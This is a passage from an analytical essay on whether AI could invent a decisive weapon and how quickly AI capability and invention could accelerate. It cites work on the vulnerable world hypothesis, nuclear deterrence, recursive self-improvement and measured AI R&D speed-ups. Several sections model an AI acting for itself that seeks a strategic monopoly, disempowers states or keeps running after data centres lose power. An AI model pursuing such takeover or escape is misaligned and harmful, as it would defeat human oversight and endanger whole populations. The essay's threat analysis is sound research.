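A better argument for the supporters is that people have done little work on the problem so far. Suppose the job requires at least as much work as people have already done and at most ten billion times as much, with each factor of ten equally likely. An AI that did a thousand times as much work would have a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and one that did a million times as much would have a 60 per cent chance. However, an AI might do a million times as much thinking but only ten times as many experiments. If the missing work is experiments, its chance is 10 per cent. All these figures assume that the machines are possible.

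### The urn of inventions

An AI might also invent something that nobody has proposed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. People haven't made such an invention so far, but they keep inventing things, and they can't undo an invention once it's made.

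Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear explosion at home from ordinary materials. Governments could not control the ingredients, and among the millions of people able to build such a weapon, a few would use it. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real nuclear weapons are hard to make. He hypothesizes that continued advances in technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate.

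Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, thinks we can't reasonably be confident that this is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he points out that the atomic bomb itself once looked absurd. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the time, said it would "never go off", even though he had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Nobody would guess from looking at a lump of metal that it could destroy a city. Seeing why it might requires an understanding of relativity, particle physics and how chain reactions multiply, and most of that knowledge was only a few decades old at the time.

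Nielsen also compares the price of a nuclear weapon with the price of energy. Electricity with as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT costs around $50,000 wholesale, so the energy released at Hiroshima would cost less than $1 million. The price of energy therefore doesn't require a destructive weapon to cost billions.

Nielsen disagrees with people who think that if a simple process could destroy the world, nature would already have done it by accident. He argues that matter can take so many forms that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them, while somebody who understands the physics can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in it, and the first chemist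 to light a hot enough fire might set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example illustrates how a danger could stay hidden until somebody learned enough to cause it.

His view has since become gloomier. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls it "very likely" that a superintelligence would find cheap and simple ways to cause ruin. He describes an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that was supposed to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT but released that of 15 million, because the designers had wrongly thought one ingredient would do nothing. He also argues that mass destruction has come to require fewer resources. In 1900 no country could have threatened human survival. By 1960 the great powers could, but only by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering now makes world-changing destruction possible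 for much smaller groups.

Past surprises show that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but not that a cheap and decisive weapon exists. Superfluids and superconductors also surprised physicists, but neither gave anyone a way to destroy a city. Fission did, but it required rare materials and huge plants. The 1954 test surprised people who already had a hydrogen bomb and a government's money, and they learned of their mistake by running the experiment. The falling cost of destruction is better evidence for Nielsen's view, but it depends heavily on what small groups can actually do with biology, and the trial with 153 beginners found that practical skill was a serious obstacle.

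The large number of possible technologies that Nielsen describes also makes any particular weapon harder for an AI to find. He expects that nobody will ever find most of these technologies, however hard they look. Understanding narrows the search, but an AI could still miss a weapon that is possible to build.

The urn can't tell us how likely a black ball is, as a short calculation shows. Suppose people have made n inventions without a black ball, and that before the first draw every possible share of black balls, from none to all, seemed equally likely. Then:

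chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws = m / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 safe inventions, an AI that made another 10,000 would have a 50 per cent chance of drawing a black ball. If we had instead started out thinking there was an even chance that the urn held no black balls, the same record would count strongly in favour of that possibility, and the chance of drawing one would fall to about 1 in 20,000. The difference comes entirely from what we assumed at the start. The record is also biased, because a civilization that had drawn a black ball would not be around to count its inventions.

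### What would make an invention decisive

A black ball would not necessarily help an AI that wanted to win. If anyone can make a weapon cheaply, the first to discover it soon loses the lead. Anything that destroyed civilization would also endanger an AI that still depended on power stations and chip factories. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the AI needs an invention that is easy for it to make and hard for everyone else, at least until it has won. The invention has to work, the AI has to produce enough of it, and opponents must be unable to retaliate.

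Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it power over everyone else. In 1947 it had only about a dozen. The Soviet Union still tightened its control over Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. Self-copying machines would remove the problem of quantity, which is one reason molecular manufacturing is so prominent in these arguments.

Defence analysts have begun to take seriously the possibility that AI could invent new weapons. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, described this possibility to a Senate subcommittee. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" first among the five. His example is an AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that one cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to launch its own.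 This would need very little industry, and AI is already good at the relevant skills. But Mitre also notes that in military history, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than discovering it first. An AI without armed forces would have little ability to adopt a new weapon.

Disabling an enemy's cyberweapons would also leave its nuclear weapons in place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. An AI that wanted to overpower everyone would need a strategic monopoly. According to the paper, AI might lead to one by revealing where submarines and mobile missiles are hidden, by making missile defence reliable, or in some way nobody has foreseen.

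Faster research could threaten the submarines that nuclear states rely on for retaliation. OpenAI asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century's worth, before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The science would already be fifty years ahead of what people had expected by the time that submarine retired. This scenario is only about the speed of research, and navies would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans.

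The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will make nuclear retaliation avoidable. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and that defenders have many ways to respond, including decoys, random movements, computers with no outside connection, and other means of delivering their weapons. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a country has N submarines at sea and an attacker can destroy each one with probability p, independently of the others, then:

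chance of no retaliation = pᴺ

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all and escaping retaliation. Even at 99 per cent, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker's odds improve if the submarines share a weakness, because a method that finds one would then probably find them all. But the attacker would have to rely on that method without fully testing it.

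Fearon is more worried that AGI will let small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger closer to Bostrom's black ball than to a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks a rival is about to get a wonder weapon might attack first, even if the weapon would never have worked.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such fears could keep the peace, because any state that tried to gain a monopoly through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat of sabotage isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons.

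An AI acting for itself might not care about losing cities and populations, as states do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a superintelligence its makers couldn't control might disempower both the United States and China. With copies in several countries, it would offer no obvious target, and its victims might blame each other. Governments could still cut the power to data centres, but this would do great harm to their own countries and would work only if the AI had not yet found another way to run.

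Countries can also prepare for inventions they can't predict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on surviving a rival's breakthrough instead of trying to win the race. They propose making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their plan is for a contest between states and depends on having enough time to respond.

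## How fast and how far capability could rise

How much time governments would have to respond depends on how quickly AI systems get better at thinking, how quickly somebody turns that thinking into a working invention, and how quickly somebody makes enough of the invention to matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call rapid progress at these three stages an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion, and expect each to help set off the next. But rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee it at the next. An AI that improves every week could still have to wait a year for a factory, as the designers at Los Alamos had to wait for uranium.

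### One system or many firms

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would improve. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start improving its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. He called the result "FOOM" and expected it to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. He thought a single project could do this alone, because an AI that rewrites its own code doesn't have to wait for suppliers, customers or other researchers.

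Yudkowsky's chapter from the same year compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the physicists pulled a control rod out further, the reaction rose a little and levelled off. After the last step it kept rising, doubling every two minutes, because each fission now caused an average of 1.0006 others. Yudkowsky argued that AI could have a similar threshold. Progress would die away if each improvement led to 0.9994 further ones, but would keep growing if it led to 1.0006. An AI just below the threshold might look almost the same as one just above it.

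Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but across the whole economy. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed, and now doubles about every 15 years. Another change of that size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Britain industrialised first, but it traded with its neighbours, who copied its machines and caught up. Hanson thought AI projects would likewise do best by buying tools and ideas from each other, and that a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind.

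He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to outgrow the rest of the economy by making tools that help it make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had much the same plan in the 1960s. His ideas were excellent, but his team never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied, as he had about culture, that better tools had left people's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

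The AI companies of 2026 resemble UberTool in using their own models to build better ones. But as Hanson expected, several of them compete, and they buy chips from the same few suppliers. They also try to stop their ideas from spreading. When outside evaluators examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company removed much of the evidence from the evaluators' report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the evidence might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

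A lead also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the efficiency of the best AI software doubles every year, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If efficiency doubles every month, the leader's software is 64 times as efficient. Hanson could therefore be right about AI development today, and Yudkowsky could be right about a later period if progress ever becomes that fast.

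### When improvement feeds on itself

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that there might not be, because ideas can become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far). When efficiency doubles, the same job takes half the computing power, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

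Suppose that AIs do all the research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that the AIs take a year to double the cumulative effort. Efficiency has then grown by a factor of 2^r, so the AIs now work 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling takes twice as much work, because the total is twice as large. So:

length of next round = length of this round × 2 / 2^r

The table follows five rounds.

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
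|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time | 11 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| Gain in efficiency | 6 times | 32 times | 181 times |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving but each round of improvement takes longer than the last, whereas the rounds get shorter when r is above 1. If r were 1.5, every round after the fifth would finish within seven months of it, however many there were. An unlimited number of rounds can't literally fit into seven months, so at some point r would have to fall or the software would have to reach a limit.

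The limit could be a long way off. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Under the table's assumptions, a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency would take about three years if r were 1.5, 17 years if r were 1, and 240,000 years if r were 0.5.

Unfortunately, nobody knows r at all precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that estimates from several kinds of software generally put it above 1, and they conclude that the chance of an accelerating loop is roughly even. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple method that works when progress has been steady:

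r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

They assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, since staff and computing power for experiments have both grown at about that rate. They also use an estimate that efficiency has tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the boundary. The other estimates they collect give very different values of r.

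| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that extra effort hasn't brought a matching gain in efficiency, r is lower than these figures suggest.

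People still do much of the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't yet double research effort. For progress to accelerate by itself, each doubling of efficiency must multiply research effort by more than 2^(1/r). If r is 1, research effort must more than double.

Cunningham and colleagues test this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so for progress to keep accelerating, each point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, its engineers went from reporting no clear benefit from AI to reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive.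 Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to keep accelerating, though they think it is getting stronger.

Their conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, research would need to become only 1.4 times as productive with each doubling, and the loop would already be accelerating. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up every part of research.

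### Does scarce computing power break the loop?

The calculation with fixed chips assumes that twice as many AI researchers can do twice as much useful research. But AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. In 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If a company doubles its AI researchers without buying more chips, twice as many researchers have to share the same computing power for experiments.

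Better researchers could choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones, but it isn't clear how much this would help. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's colleagues, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power for experiments in AI companies, but their results were inconclusive. As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

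Some improvements in software may also help only in larger models. As an extreme example, suppose an AI's ability equals the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality counts only up to the number of units of computing power. With 100 units, raising the quality from 10 to 100 would raise ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 would add nothing unless computing power also increased.

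AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If training involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Making that step even cheaper could save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A company in the middle of one would see its progress accelerate and might reasonably expect this to continue, until the step AI couldn't improve limited further gains.

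More capable AI earns more money, which a company can spend on more chips, so it can escape a shortage if its suppliers keep up. This is another feedback loop, but a slower one, because chip factories, data centres and power stations take time to build. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### What AI companies have measured

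Internal data from AI companies would do more than theory to settle how fast and how far capability could rise. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that AI completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI either led or collaborated closely with people. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

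The share of work that Claude leads doesn't show how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if Claude instantly finished the 26 per cent it leads and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the remaining work, which would raise that figure, but people have to spend time checking its output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. By August, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

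The amount of code is a poor measure as well. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reported that Anthropic's engineers were submitting about five times as many changes to its code as six months earlier, but Anthropic cautioned in its report that more code isn't necessarily better code. Choosing what to try next is probably more important, and AI has been improving at that too. When Anthropic compared decisions by human researchers with Claude's in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

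In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

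METR then made its own estimate after working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to staff and to the scores of unreleased models. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but said this was very uncertain.

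The estimate of 1.9 also depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers lowers the result to 1.4, perhaps because the early scores of Anthropic's models understated their ability, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison.

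Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The evaluators saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but their view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and they had little confidence in it.

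Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

A twofold speed-up doesn't show that the loop is now sustaining itself, because that depends on whether each new model raises the speed again. If the next model makes research no faster, the company has had a one-off benefit, as it would from any good tool. Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure partly because it included newer models. That could mean the speed is still rising, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

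Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If a gain that size had come from a 16-point improvement, it would have passed the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but the new model may have improved by more than 16 points. Infobae also reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

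A more important limitation of the data for weapons is that the benchmarks mostly measure well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve AI from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. They and Reed argue that AI could improve much faster at the narrow abilities. A self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI needs only those, so an intelligence explosion could happen without making AI correspondingly better at running a factory or a laboratory.

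### From better AI to new inventions

Cotra forecasts the fastest pace of invention. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would develop successors and new technologies far faster than people could. She expects them to have "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two into this process.

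Cotra forecasts rapid progress because she assumes that a shortage of good researchers is mainly what holds technology back. That may be largely true of molecular manufacturing, because so few people have worked on it, although difficult experiments have slowed it too. It is less plausible for spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. A one-tonne craft at 90 per cent of that speed has about as much energy as all American power stations generate in seven or eight years. The AIs might design one within two years, but launching it would require far more industry than the world could spare, so Cotra's forecast also depends on very fast production.

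MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of technological progress in less than a decade, based on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continue. At that time, the cost of running AI of a given ability was falling tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow much faster.

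MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. To be cautious about experiments and equipment, they raise this to 10,000 times. Even in their conservative projection, where the largest training runs stop growing and better AI software doesn't speed up further software improvements, AI research effort increases ten-million-fold.

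MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of such fast progress assumes that much more thinking can make up for slow experiments. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold acceleration is impossible if irreducible tests take more than a tenth of research time, whether AI effort grows 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, much as MIRI does, that better planning and simulations would make many tests unnecessary. They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to bring the total to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

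That is a reasonable defence of the average, but it has little bearing on any particular weapon. A century of progress in mathematics, for example, could raise the average without enriching any uranium. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how strange a tenfold acceleration would feel by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that decade, physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. This would also require building the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford ten times as fast, so industry would have to speed up as well as science.

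Their comparison is more useful for thinking about how others would respond. If technology advances ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed, governments are in much the same position as if technology had kept its old pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An AI could therefore leave its opponents short of time even if it took longer than a week to invent everything.

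Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts a similar speed for biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, but he doesn't think it could transform the world in days. He argues that other factors limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals take time to grow, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws restrict what people may do, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will hold AI back a great deal at first, but that it will gradually find ways around some of them.

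Amodei bases his tenfold speed-up on the view that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. New tools for editing genes or reading DNA, for example, made thousands of other experiments possible. He thinks many such tools could have come much earlier, and that a large number of brilliant AI researchers would find the next ones faster. This may well be right for biology, where a new technique can spread to thousands of existing laboratories. A nuclear programme, however, depends on large plants and on materials that governments guard, so a new technique would help only if it made the plants much smaller or unnecessary.

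He is cautious about invention but still worries about AI improvement. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and from the much slower process of people adopting those products. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also have to learn many jobs by doing them, and that people will give it responsibility only gradually where mistakes are dangerous.

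Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts a slow pace because it assumes that people and institutions will continue to decide where AI may act. This assumption fits hospitals and banks well but AI companies less well, since they can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it. METR's findings suggest that such use has already made a difference. An AI acting against people's wishes wouldn't wait for approval either, but it would still have to learn from practice, and a secret project gets less practice than a product with millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change the world, and want policy to focus on keeping power from AI.

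### How hard is each technology?

These forecasts say a lot about how capable AI could become, but much less about the technologies it is supposed to invent. Epoch AI complains that this is normal. It thinks very rapid improvement in AI is quite plausible once AI automates all of AI research, but that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult it would be to develop nanotechnology or other futuristic technologies. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, so one speed of progress can't apply to both. Epoch AI proposes a three-step procedure:

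1. Pick a technology and define it concretely, such as a space probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they think and what physical equipment they have.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Economists have studied how AI could affect economic growth, but growth in a country's total output doesn't show when a particular machine will exist. Epoch AI knows of one public example of the kind of analysis it wants, Binder's calculation of how fast a robot workforce could expand a simple solar power system.

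Engineers have sometimes described a technology correctly long before anyone could build it. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world through satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before anyone did. Epoch AI admits that it picked such examples because they succeeded, and that a list of failed proposals might be much less encouraging.

A superintelligence would presumably think of things that people can't, which makes its progress hard to estimate. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter AIs could too. Otherwise, a superintelligence might still manage it, but anyone who expects it to would have to explain which of its extra abilities would make the difference.

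Researchers applying the procedure to known nuclear weapons can draw on a long public record of costs, staff and delays. Their answer will depend greatly on whether they assume in step two that the AI has a state's industry or a single rented server. For molecular manufacturing, they would have to estimate how many experiments each missing step might need. They can't begin the procedure for a weapon that nobody has thought of, because there is nothing to define.
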